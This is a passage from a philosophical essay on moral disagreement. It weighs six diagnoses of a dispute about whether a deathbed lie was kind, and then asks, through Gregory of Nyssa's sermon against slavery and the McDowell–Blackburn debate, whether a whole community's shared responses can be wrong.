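Some surveys concern decisions very like the daughter's. Kıraç Utku and Şengür (2025), in *Truth-Telling to Palliative Care Patients from the Relatives’ Point of View*, surveyed 100 relatives caring for terminally ill patients in Türkiye, and 67% did not favour informing the patient. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* describes a survey, which included questions about children with cancer, in which 98% of American cancer doctors thought they were responsible for telling a patient the diagnosis. Japanese doctors were more likely to leave this to the family, but few did (16%, against 7% of the Americans). They were also far more likely to fear that the patient would face stigma and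 isolation if the community found out (63% against 7%).

These surveys show that many people would have sympathised with the daughter and many others would not. But the Japanese doctors who feared stigma were making a prediction, and Ana and Ben's disagreement isn't about a prediction. The respondents also said what people should do, not whether concealment was kind.

A shared culture does not always produce agreement either, even within a family whose members may share a language and a religion. Hu and colleagues found that conflicts often arose within Chinese families when the patient was near death and relatives had to decide whether to continue treatment or whether to tell the whole truth.

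None of this research tested whether people who agree about the facts and have heard each other's arguments also agree about whether a contested act was kind. Agreement about clear cases is no substitute for that evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben would agree about 98 acts out of 100. Before Ana asks Ben about the lie, she has good reason to expect him to agree. Once he has heard all her arguments and still disagrees, she knows that the lie is one of the two acts they disagree about.

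### Six diagnoses

Philosophers have explained disagreements like this one in at least six ways. These explanations differ on whether Ana's and Ben's verdicts can both be correct, and on what the two friends could usefully do next.

| Diagnosis | Could both verdicts be correct? | What could still help |
|---|---|---|
| One of them is blind to something | No | Looking at the case again |
| They have different concepts | Yes, because they don't conflict | Explaining what each means |
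| They are negotiating what *kind* should mean | Yes, as each now uses the word | Discussing what the word is for |
| Neither is at fault | Yes, each from its own perspective | Perhaps nothing, and perhaps nothing needs to |
| There is no fact about whether the lie was kind | No, neither is | Dropping the question |
| They differ in attitude | They can't both be accepted | Anything that changes attitudes |

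Ana and Ben would each choose the first of these and say that the other is blind. On this view they really do disagree, and people do miss things. Leo didn't notice how embarrassed the boy was after falling over until his mother mentioned it. But Ana and Ben have already told each other everything they noticed, so if one of them is still blind, it must be to how much something matters. Each can also accuse the other of blindness just as easily. Unless Ana can find a reason to distrust Ben's judgement that doesn't depend on his verdict, such as an old grievance about a hidden illness, her only evidence that he is blind is that he doesn't think the lie was kind.

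Ana and Ben might have different concepts, Ana having learned the comfort pattern and Ben the openness pattern. Both could then be reasonable and correct, but they would have nothing to disagree about. An example from Hare makes this hard to accept. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals and learns their word for *good*. He finds that they apply it to people who are bold and collect many scalps, whereas he applies *good* to people who are meek and gentle. If the two words simply meant different things, the missionary and the cannibals could both be right, but they plainly disagree about how to live.

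*Good* is a thin concept, so the example doesn't settle the matter for *kind*. David Chalmers (2011) proposed a more general test in *Verbal Disputes*, which is to forbid the disputed word and see whether people still disagree. Without *kind*, Ana would say that the daughter gave her father what a loving person would give him, and Ben would say that she let him down. They still disagree, so the dispute isn't only about a word, though forbidding the word might have changed the dispute slightly.

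David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that people can genuinely disagree even if they use a word in different senses, because they may be negotiating what it *should* mean. In one of their examples, two people who know all about the racehorse Secretariat's career argue over whether the horse was an athlete. Each may be using *athlete* correctly in their own sense, but each is also recommending that sense to the other. People can have good reason to care about who gets to use a word and how. For example, officials may allow a method of interrogation if they don't count it as torture.

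*Kind* matters in a similar way, because people praise kindness and teach it to children. If Ana persuades Ben, he will praise people who do what the daughter did. This diagnosis explains why they keep arguing after they have shared all the facts. One problem is that Ana thinks she is talking about the daughter, not about English. Plunkett and Sundell can reply that people often negotiate over words without realising it. But Ana and Ben could agree on how to use the word for an evening and still disagree about the lie.

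It is also unclear how anyone wins a negotiation. If one way of using *kind* is better than the other, Ana or Ben can be wrong about that, and they still face a hard case, now about which use is better. If neither way is better, the negotiation is a contest between preferences.

Max Kölbel (2004) defended a different possibility in *Faultless Disagreement*. A disagreement is faultless if one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither is mistaken. People often think this about taste, as with the two friends who shared a curry. It is an attractive account of Ana and Ben's disagreement too, because both know the facts, have listened carefully and have reasoned well.

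Ana can't easily accept this while she holds her own view, though. If she believes that the lie was kind, she must think that Ben believes something false, and a false belief is a mistake even if nobody could blame him for it. Kölbel avoids this problem by letting the truth of some judgements vary with a person's perspective. Ana could instead say that Ben is mistaken but not to blame, which doesn't require truth to vary in this way. But people don't seem to regard the other side even as blameless in every moral disagreement. In one of the stories that Barrett and colleagues used, a man struck someone weak because he sincerely believed that toughening people up was praiseworthy. His belief did not count as an excuse in any of the ten societies. That was a clear case of harm, however, and people might be more forgiving of Ben.

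Or there may be no fact about whether the lie was kind. People developed the concept while dealing with hungry children and frightened friends, and they may never have settled how to weigh comfort against honesty at a deathbed, just as the makers of Hart's park rule never settled what to do about toy cars. This diagnosis doesn't require that anyone has missed something, and it explains why no argument settles the question. But it implies that Ana and Ben are both wrong to be so sure, and their disagreement isn't enough to establish it. Dworkin insisted that "there is no right answer" needs its own defence, like any other claim. Someone who can't tell whether the lie was kind has a reason to say "I don't know", but that is a weaker claim than "there is nothing to know". To defend the stronger claim, one would have to show that everything that gives *kind* its meaning leaves this case open,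 and nobody has a complete account of what gives it that meaning.

Expressivists, who hold that moral judgements express attitudes, offer the remaining diagnosis. In the 1940s, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Suppose two people want to dine together. One suggests a restaurant with music, but the other doesn't want music and suggests somewhere else. They may agree about everything on offer at both restaurants, but they can't both get what they want. Stevenson thought moral disagreements were often like this, and that beliefs mattered in them mainly because they could change people's attitudes. His account explains how Ana and Ben can agree about all the facts and still disagree, and why neither can dismiss the disagreement as they might a difference about curry.

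But diners clash because they have to choose one restaurant. The father is dead, and Ana and Ben have nothing to decide together. An expressivist can answer that they are still deciding how to treat dying people in future, and what to teach Leo. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why they are arguing about *kindness*. Ben might come to approve of the lie because it kept the peace in a difficult family, and still deny that it was kind. He and Ana would then both approve of the lie, and they would still disagree. The expressivist must find a more specific attitude that they don't share, such as the warmth people feel towards someone who has been good to another person. That attitude is hard to describe without mentioning kindness, which is the difficulty McDowell found with amusement and the funny.

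Different hard cases may call for different diagnoses. The easiest to reject here is that Ana and Ben just have different concepts, since they would still disagree if they stopped using the word. Choosing between the other diagnoses depends partly on wider questions about truth and attitude that one conversation can't answer. But Ana and Ben can decide whether to keep talking without first choosing a diagnosis.

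### Cavell on arguing without agreeing

In *The Claim of Reason* (1979), Cavell argued that philosophers had misunderstood what moral argument was for. *The Grammar of Moral Disagreement*, a short account of his view, describes two assumptions that he rejected. One is that an argument is rational only if it starts from premises everyone accepts and leads, by steps everyone can follow, to a conclusion everyone must accept. The other is that people argue about morality in order to agree on what someone ought to do.

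Ordinary moral arguments often don't go like this. Ben can reject Ana's premise that the father came to no harm. He can accept the premise but deny that it makes the lie kind. Or he can grant that the lie was kind but think the daughter should have done something else. None of these replies would show him to be incompetent at moral argument, because Ana's reasons were not meant as a proof.

In Cavell's view, a moral argument can succeed by making clear what each person is prepared to take responsibility for. Ben asks Ana whether she would want Leo to lie to her if she were dying. If she says yes, she has committed herself to that answer, and Ben knows more about her. If she says no, she has to explain why the father was different. Ana can ask Ben whether he would have told the father the truth himself and stayed in the room afterwards. They may still disagree, but Ben might now ask Ana never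 to speak for him in a hospital, and she might promise not to.

Only some remarks count as reasons for a moral judgement. Stevenson held that a speaker may offer any fact as a reason if he thinks it will change the listener's attitude. Cavell objected that this leaves out what makes an argument moral. Ben might change Ana's attitude by telling her that somebody she envies agrees with him, but that would give her no reason to think the lie was unkind. A speaker can't choose which facts are relevant, though he may have to decide how much weight to give them and stand by that decision.

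There is some evidence that people who disagree share a sense of what is relevant. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* reports that groups of participants in the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil broadly agreed on which kinds of moral argument applied to positions on questions from national opinion surveys. People who know which arguments apply to an opinion can follow an argument against their own view, as Ana follows Ben's remark about the planned journey, though they may not find it persuasive. The participants were recruited online in four countries, so they can't represent humanity.

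Cavell also thought that people could live in the same moral world without agreeing, but that "we do have to know and respect one another's differences". This involves trying to understand how things look to the other person, and not assuming that everybody else is like oneself. This is sensible advice, given how badly the participants in Marti and colleagues' experiment guessed what others thought. For Ana, it means finding out how the lie looks to someone who thinks a dying man should be able to say goodbye.

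One worry is that people can take full responsibility for a terrible view. A bully may state his position clearly, accept all its consequences and never contradict himself. Cavell answers that when someone has made his position clear, others still have to judge whether they can respect it. That is true, but it means that responsibility can't replace correctness. If Ana finds Ben's view respectable, she has judged that a decent person could hold it, but she may still think it is false. Cavell has explained how their argument can be worth having, but he hasn't shown which of them is right, or that neither is.

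### How sure should Ana be?

McDowell allows that some questions about how to act have no single right answer, so Ana might be mistaken in two ways. The lie may have been unkind, or there may be no correct verdict on it, in which case Ben isn't failing to see anything. Her conviction can't rule out either possibility, because Ben feels just as sure.

Disagreement between equally reliable judges gives McDowell's call for humility a more definite application than a general reminder that selfishness distorts people's judgement. The philosopher David Christensen (2007) imagined two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They are equally good at arithmetic, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Each should become less confident, since neither has reason to think the other made the mistake. If Ben has usually been as good a judge of kindness as Ana, his disagreement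 with her about the lie should likewise make her less sure of her verdict.

Some philosophers doubt that the comparison applies to ethics. Adam Elga argued in 2007 that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so they have no reason to regard each other as equally good judges. But Ana and Ben agree about nearly everything else to do with kindness, which makes it harder for either to dismiss the other. Ana also has no equivalent of adding up the bill again on paper. She can only think about the lie again, using the same sense of what matters that led her to disagree with Ben.

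Ana doesn't have to give up her verdict. If everyone abandoned a moral judgement whenever a sensible friend disagreed, people would seldom defend an unpopular one, and some unpopular judgements are correct. But she should hold it less firmly after talking to Ben, and be slower to say that he simply isn't seeing it. A third friend who agreed with her could restore some of her confidence if he had thought about the lie for himself. His agreement would count for less if he and Ana had learned what kindness was from the same people.

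## Could a whole community be wrong, and whose responses count?

A community can learn its moral concepts from the same people, so its members may all agree and still be wrong. Slavery is the obvious example. In about 380, Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now central Turkey, preached a sermon against owning slaves. He asked his listeners how many coins the image of God was worth. Historians often describe the sermon as the most complete attack on slavery to survive from the ancient world.

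Hardly anyone agreed with Gregory, and most of the free people whose views survive treated slavery as an ordinary part of life. Owners in the Roman Empire could flog their slaves and sell children away from their parents, and freed slaves often bought slaves of their own. Gregory's elder brother, Basil of Caesarea, who was also a bishop, thought some people were better off belonging to someone wiser.

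If moral judgements are correct only when they match a shared response, Gregory seems to have been mistaken by definition:

1. Whether slavery is unjust in a community depends on how people there respond to it.
2. Almost everyone in Gregory's community responded to it without horror.
3. So slavery wasn't unjust there, and Gregory was wrong to say that it was.

Patkowski discusses the same objection through the example of someone who thinks her community is wrong to keep girls out of school. If moral reality in that community consists partly of responses that favour educating only boys, she seems to have misdescribed it. The argument also implies that slavery became unjust when enough people turned against it, even if owners treated their slaves exactly as before.

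This is a serious objection to the appeal to shared response if the appeal means that people's responses make a verdict true. The objection defeats that version of the appeal if the responses that count are those of the people around the speaker.

Gregory's case is compatible with the background reading, on which people need shared responses only to have a concept at all. Gregory and his neighbours shared many responses. They would have agreed that a judge who took bribes was unjust, and they knew that a master could be cruel to a slave. Two centuries earlier, the emperor Antoninus Pius had ruled that intolerably cruel masters must sell the slaves they mistreated. Gregory's neighbours could therefore understand what he was saying and be wrong to reject it. The case is even easier to reconcile with the invitation reading. Gregory invited his listeners to share his horror, and he wasn't mistaken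 just because most of them declined.

A critic could reply that people's responses help determine which concept they have. Perhaps the Romans' word for *unjust* didn't apply to owning slaves, and they were using it correctly. But then it meant something like "unjust to a free person", and Gregory could have objected that they needed a better word. The Romans' mistake would have been in their concepts instead of their judgements, and they would still have had something to learn from him.

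### Who are "we"?

Someone who wants to keep the truth-making reading could count the responses of a different group. The simplest choice is people today, who are nearly all horrified by slavery. Gregory would then be right, but only because people born sixteen centuries later agree with him. Counting people today also means that nobody now can be right about an injustice that almost everyone else accepts. But if Gregory's neighbours could all be wrong, there is no obvious reason why people now couldn't be.

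It is also hard to say who belongs to a community. Gregory wrote that his sister Macrina persuaded their mother to live with her former maids as equals, sharing their food and table. In that household, Gregory's view might have been the common one. Patkowski points out that people often write about relativism as if each society were uniform, when people within a society disagree all the time. If local agreement made moral judgements true, whether Gregory was right could depend on whether we counted his family or his province as the community.

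The claim that nearly everyone accepted slavery also leaves out the slaves. Some clearly did not accept it, and ran away so persistently that their owners fitted them with iron collars. One late Roman collar is inscribed with an offer of a gold coin to anyone who seizes the wearer and returns him to his master, Zoninus.

Including the slaves makes the count fairer, but counting still doesn't work. They were probably a minority of the population, so they would have lost a vote. Running away also shows only that a person hates being a slave, and the freed slaves who bought slaves evidently didn't all object to slavery itself. The number of slaves mattered far less than what they could tell other people about slavery.

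A larger group, such as the whole human species, avoids the problem of local boundaries. But people across the world agree much more about what is good than about what to do when good things conflict. Many large societies also accepted slavery for most of recorded history, so most people who had lived by 1700 might well have disagreed with Gregory. Counting future people too would make the answer depend on opinions that nobody can know yet. Even unanimity might not be enough. Patkowski cites Bernard Williams's point that if the whole world came to accept one set of norms, it wouldn't follow that people had accepted them because of how things really are.

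McDowell would look to virtuous people instead. He says that when there is a right answer about what to do, a virtuous person should be able to tell what it is. Since virtue may be rare, one person could be right when the rest of their society is wrong. But someone then has to judge who is virtuous. Gregory and Basil grew up in the same devout family, and the Church honours both as saints, so their reputations don't settle which of them to trust about slavery. If people trust Gregory *because* he condemned slavery, they have already assumed that slavery is wrong, so his judgement can't then support that conclusion. Hume's account of good critics avoids this circularity by listing qualities that people can check separately, but Basil seems to have had most of them.

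*Second Nature, Phronesis, and Ethical Outlooks* suggests why good judges can disagree so badly. It argues that McDowell conflates two results of a moral education: practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, and a particular ethical outlook. If practical wisdom doesn't require a particular outlook, Basil may have wisely applied an outlook that was wrong about slaves. Aristotle, from whom McDowell takes his picture of the virtuous person, thought that some human beings were slaves by nature.

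McDowell accepts that there is no way to identify the virtuous in advance (replies from a 1999 colloquium in Münster, in Willaschek 2000, *Reason and Nature*). He says a vice can be as much "second nature" as a virtue, meaning that upbringing can make either feel natural. To decide which of two people sees a matter correctly, one has to think about the matter itself. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that "the virtuous would be horrified by slavery" can't be evidence that slavery is horrifying.

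Asking who is well placed to judge is less circular. Someone who has been a slave knows things about slavery that an owner doesn't, and we can say so before finding out what either of them thinks of it. But someone well placed can still judge badly. A person born into slavery may have learned to think that she deserves it, and a freed slave may have reasons to defend a system in which he now owns people.

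The last candidate is people as they would be after reflection. Gregory's neighbours accepted slavery, but they might have rejected it if they had thought harder. Patkowski describes a suggestion like this from Crispin Wright, that people's deepest moral tendencies may differ from the judgements they actually make. For this to work, something in human nature would have to make people who reflect properly reach the same judgements.

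Nobody knows whether careful reflection would lead a whole community to see its mistake. Aristotle reflected on slavery about as carefully as anyone in the ancient world. He knew that some people thought it contrary to nature, and he examined their arguments and rejected them. A defender of the response-based view can say that he didn't reflect long enough or well enough, which is surely true. But if "well enough" means "until he saw that slavery was wrong", the view is circular again, because it uses the wrongness of slavery to decide whose responses count.

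So no group's agreement can make ethical judgements true in the way the truth-making reading requires. If one can identify the group's members without first deciding whether slavery is unjust, they might all be wrong about slavery. If the group includes only people who are right about it, their agreement can't explain what makes them right. The merit formula does better here, because slavery could merit horror even if nobody felt it. But to show that slavery did merit horror, one has to discuss what owners did to slaves.

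### Does sensibility theory encourage complacency?

Simon Blackburn has a related complaint about sensibility theory, the position that McDowell and Wiggins share. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), he called the theory a disguise for a "conservative and ultimately self-serving complacency". If Basil thinks he simply sees that some people are fit to be slaves, he can dismiss Gregory's disagreement as blindness.

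Blackburn's argument, as Ross and Turner (2005) explain in *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency*, depends on separating the facts a person takes in when she makes a moral judgement from the attitude she responds with. On his view, she could describe those facts without moral language, and because they are separate from her attitude, she can always look at them again and ask whether the attitude is a good one to have. McDowell combines her grasp of the facts and her attitude in a single state, which some philosophers call a "besire" because it is partly a belief and partly a desire. Blackburn thinks this leaves her no way to ask whether the attitude suits the facts.

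Blackburn's example is a bully at a boarding school who teases a shy new boy. The bully "just sees" that such boys are there to be teased. Blackburn says that sensibility theory gives the bully a "perfect defense", meaning a reason not to listen, though he doesn't say that nobody could change the bully's mind.

Peter Ross and Dale Turner generally favour Blackburn's kind of non-cognitivism, but they reject this argument for it. They say that the bully probably shares most people's view of teasing and is letting other feelings override it, so a good talking-to may be enough. If he doesn't share it, other people can try to educate his responses, and both theories allow for this. On Blackburn's account, a person gets her more general attitudes largely from her culture, and they determine how she reacts to particular facts. To reform the bully, a non-cognitivist must change his general attitudes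 and a sensibility theorist must change what he is able to see, but in practice they would do much the same things.

Ross and Turner also say that Blackburn misunderstands what McDowell means by seeing. People's ability to see moral features depends on training, and more training can reveal features they missed before. Someone who hears jazz as noise may later hear it as music. Since this training includes giving reasons and pointing to examples, it needn't amount to brainwashing.

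Education can change what people see, which is a good reply to the claim that McDowell's theory locks them into their present views. But this doesn't show which kinds of education help them see better. Slave owners also trained their children's responses, teaching them not to be horrified by slavery.

A better answer is that "I see it and you don't" is a poor reason to ignore someone. If a passenger shouts that there is a child in the road, a driver who sees no child still brakes, because he knows he could have missed a child who was really there. People who think there are moral facts to see have the same reason to listen to their critics. Many of them won't listen, but a slave owner who followed Blackburn could be just as stubborn. He could look at the facts again, ask whether his attitude was a good one, and find that he still approved of it.

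Blackburn's argument is more persuasive when a concept itself is corrupt. In 1851 an American doctor, Samuel Cartwright, claimed that slaves who ran away had a disease, which he named *drapetomania*. Separating the fact that people escaped from the idea that wanting to escape was a sickness helps explain what was wrong with this word. Ross and Turner report Blackburn's view that people who refuse to make such distinctions lose the means to criticise objectionable categories. But McDowell doesn't have to accept every concept people have used. He can say that nobody ever had drapetomania, because escaping from slavery never merited being treated as a symptom. He can also separate the description from the evaluation in this case without thinking the same is possible for *kind* or *cruel*.

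### Which view copes better with relativism?

Blackburn argued in 1999 that non-cognitivism also deals better with ethical relativism, the idea that all ways of life are equally good and all moral judgements equally true. Patkowski quotes his argument that if truth lies in a community's shared responses, different communities seem to generate different truths. Blackburn compares such communities to dogs and human beings, which live in different worlds of smell without either being right. On his own view, someone who says that slavery was wrong in ancient Rome is taking a stand against slavery, not reporting any community's responses, and the fact that Romans felt differently gives her no reason to change her position.

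Simon Kirchin replied in 2000 that a sensibility theorist can say much the same. She can condemn Roman slavery from within her own moral outlook, using her actual sensitivity to suffering and injustice. The theory does not require her to step outside that outlook and declare all outlooks equal. Kirchin thought that Blackburn had exaggerated the importance of truth to the question. The two theories differ about moral truth, but defenders of both have to explain what entitles someone to prefer her own outlook, and they can do so in similar ways. He added that relativism remains something of a threat to both.

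Kirchin seems right that neither side has a clear advantage. *Quasi-realism and Relativism*, A. W. Moore's review of Blackburn's book, points out that Blackburn treats an ethic as a reflection of people's attitudes and policies. People with different attitudes would then have different ethics, each with a seemingly equal claim to truth. Blackburn can answer that the claims don't look equal to anyone who holds one of the ethics. That is a fair answer, but a sensibility theorist can give it too.

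### Criticising a practice from inside

Gregory and Basil's disagreement also illustrates a question that the German philosopher Axel Honneth put to McDowell. If a good upbringing teaches people to perceive moral facts directly, how can McDowell explain conflict within a moral tradition? The brothers had much the same upbringing but saw the matter differently. Neither could settle it by appealing to his upbringing, so they would have needed some way of reasoning about it.

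Johannes Kipf and Frank Köhler raised a similar problem at the Münster colloquium. McDowell says that moral requirements appear to us as commands of reason, and he once compared people under such requirements to conscripts. Kipf and Köhler asked how conscripts could ever come to question their orders. McDowell admitted that the comparison could mislead and offered a different one. A supposed proof may seem to force a mathematician to accept its conclusion until she notices a gap in it. Similarly, someone can ask whether an apparent duty is a real one.

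McDowell's general account of such questioning uses an image from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, of sailors who must repair their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. McDowell thinks people revise their moral views similarly, relying on some convictions while they examine the rest. This gives Honneth an explanation of how criticism is possible, but little guidance on where a critic should start.

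We can start with conflicts between people's judgements about different cases. Gregory's listeners believed that every human being was made in God's image, and that nothing on earth was worth as much. Yet they bought slaves. An owner could answer, as Aristotle did, that slaves were different, but then he had to say how. Many Roman slaves were prisoners of war, or children whose parents had abandoned them. Aristotle admitted that war sometimes enslaved people who weren't slaves by nature.

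Martin Luther King did something similar in his 1963 speech in Washington. He appealed to equality and justice, which white Americans already claimed to believe in, and asked them to apply these ideals to everyone. Patkowski observes that King didn't propose a new moral system, and suspects that much successful dissent works the same way.

Consistency alone can't show which of two conflicting judgements is wrong, however, because people can remove the inconsistency by changing either one. Someone who notices that he treats slaves worse than free labourers could start treating the labourers badly too. The argument succeeds only if he is more confident that labourers deserve decent treatment than that slaves don't. Blackburn, whom Patkowski quotes, doubts that people's agreement about earlier cases always shows what would be correct in a disputed one.

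Critics can also draw attention to testimony that people have ignored. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, was astonished to meet people in the North who thought that slaves sang because they were happy. He explained in his autobiography that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy, and that the songs relieved them as tears relieve an aching heart. His readers may have had ordinary feelings about sorrow, but they hadn't felt sorry for the singers because they had misunderstood the songs.

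Societies that keep slaves tend to prevent such testimony from being heard. Roman courts normally accepted a slave's evidence only if officials had tortured him first, and courts in the American South generally refused to let black people testify against white people. When a community has silenced the people who know most about a practice, its agreement about that practice is very weak evidence. This also gives Ana and Ben a reason to be careful, since neither can ask the father what he would have wanted.

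Finally, a critic can ask what a concept is for, as Ana and Ben did with *kind*. If people call things unjust partly to protect the weak from the strong, it makes little sense to stop using the word where some people have complete power over others. An owner might reply that justice is about keeping people in their proper place. He and the critic would then have to argue about which purpose is the better reason to care about justice, and the owner would have to explain what entitled him to his own place.

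A critic can make any of these arguments without abandoning her own language. Sabina Lovibond, in *Between Tradition and Criticism* (2019), holds that ethical reflection has to begin with language inherited from others, but that this doesn't commit anyone to moral or political conservatism. Philosophy of this kind doesn't settle which practices people should keep or question. It is compatible with both Gregory's sermon and Basil's reply, so they have to argue about slavery itself.

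### Agreement and moral progress

In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following* (2025), Benedict Lane uses Wittgenstein's discussion of rules to explain when a community can make moral progress. He argues that people can make progress by inquiring together only if their judgements already largely agree. When this "deep agreement" breaks down, they can't go on as before, because they no longer agree on what would count as doing so.

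One of his examples is the mechanical ventilator. Refrigerators plainly ended the need for daily ice deliveries. Doctors with ventilators, by contrast, still had a duty to care for their patients, but it was no longer clear what that duty required when only a machine kept a patient breathing. They had to work out how to apply a familiar concept in a situation that nobody had learned to judge.

Lane's claim need not favour Gregory's neighbours, who agreed with one another about slavery and would have found his sermon disruptive. Lane compares disruption to an illness, which is bad in itself but can lead someone to live more healthily afterwards. A breakdown in agreement can show people that something they had thought natural and normal was wrong. His example is homosexuality, which many doctors once regarded as a disorder. He insists that the change in attitudes to it in the late twentieth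 century was moral progress, not merely a change.

So Lane thinks progress requires some agreement, but not about the practice people are questioning. Gregory and his listeners could disagree completely about slavery while agreeing about Scripture, suffering and what counts as an insult to God, and he couldn't have preached to them if they had agreed about nothing.

Lane leaves the question of which changes are progress to ethics. This is sensible, because a community can also restore its agreement by getting worse. After a slave revolt, the owners may all agree that they should have been harsher. This agreement would help them carry on together just as well, and we couldn't tell from Lane's account of disruption alone that they had gone wrong.

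### Outlooks that don't overlap

All the critics discussed above shared a good deal with the people they criticised. Two communities might share much less, and some philosophers conclude that Wittgenstein's view then leads to relativism. If people can give reasons only within their own practices, it seems each community is right by its own standards and can convert the other but can't reason with it.

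Piotr Szałek rejects this conclusion in *Wittgenstein, Relativism, and the Second-Person Perspective* (2025). He discusses Wittgenstein's imaginary people who price a pile of wood by the area it covers, regardless of its height. A visitor could try to show them that spreading the same logs over more ground doesn't produce more wood. If they still weren't convinced, she should suspect that she had mistranslated their word for "more". Szałek argues that people can recognise another way of life, and see how it differs from theirs, only because human beings have a great deal in common. They have similar needs and emotions, and they can address one another as "you" and acknowledge each other's point of view, an ability he calls the second-person perspective.

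Szałek considers the objection that the second-person perspective imposes a false unity on people whose practices differ. He replies that it doesn't require everyone to have the same moral or religious attitudes, because it concerns how people relate to one another. If that is all he means, his reply to the charge of relativism is limited. He has given good reasons to think that people with different outlooks can understand each other, but two people can understand each other perfectly and still disagree about whether slavery is unjust. A relativist can accept that they understand each other and say that both are right by their own standards.

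The second-person perspective may still give the slave owner a problem. He gives his slave orders, expects her to understand them and blames her if she disobeys. In doing so he treats her as someone with a mind and a will, although he also claims to own her as he owns a plough. Aristotle called a slave a living tool, but he admitted that a master could be friends with a slave as a human being. One can ask an owner to explain how a slave could be both. But masters talked to their slaves every day for thousands of years, and most never felt they had to explain it.

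In Münster, Kipf and Köhler presented McDowell with a case of clashing outlooks, in which an Indian widow wants to die on her husband's funeral pyre and a British officer wants to stop her. Each is virtuous by their own community's standards. Kipf and Köhler asked whether the widow and the officer perceive one moral fact or two, and how anyone could decide which of them was right.

McDowell answered that facts can't contradict each other, so if the widow and the officer really disagree, at most one of them is right. But he denied that there must be a test both could accept, or even that both must be able to reach the correct view. A person who discovers that others disagree can only examine her own view as carefully as possible. She may change her mind, become unsure or remain confident. McDowell added that even if the officer is right to find the custom abhorrent, it doesn't follow that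 he should step in to prevent it.

This is not relativism, but it could make it too easy to excuse people. If the correct view of slavery was beyond the reach of Gregory's neighbours, we might hesitate to blame them for missing it. Yet Gregory reached it with the same Bible and much the same education, so it can't have been out of reach for everyone in his position. The best excuse for his neighbours is that they would have found it hard to reach.

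McDowell's argument from rule-following doesn't show which of these outlooks is right. In a note to *Virtue and Reason*, he says he means to leave open whether a moral outlook as a whole is objectively the right one. The argument covers only going on correctly within an outlook, and it applies just as well to one that approved of slavery. Basil could have taught that outlook to his pupils, who could have applied it correctly or incorrectly to new cases, and applying it correctly would have meant continuing to approve of slavery.
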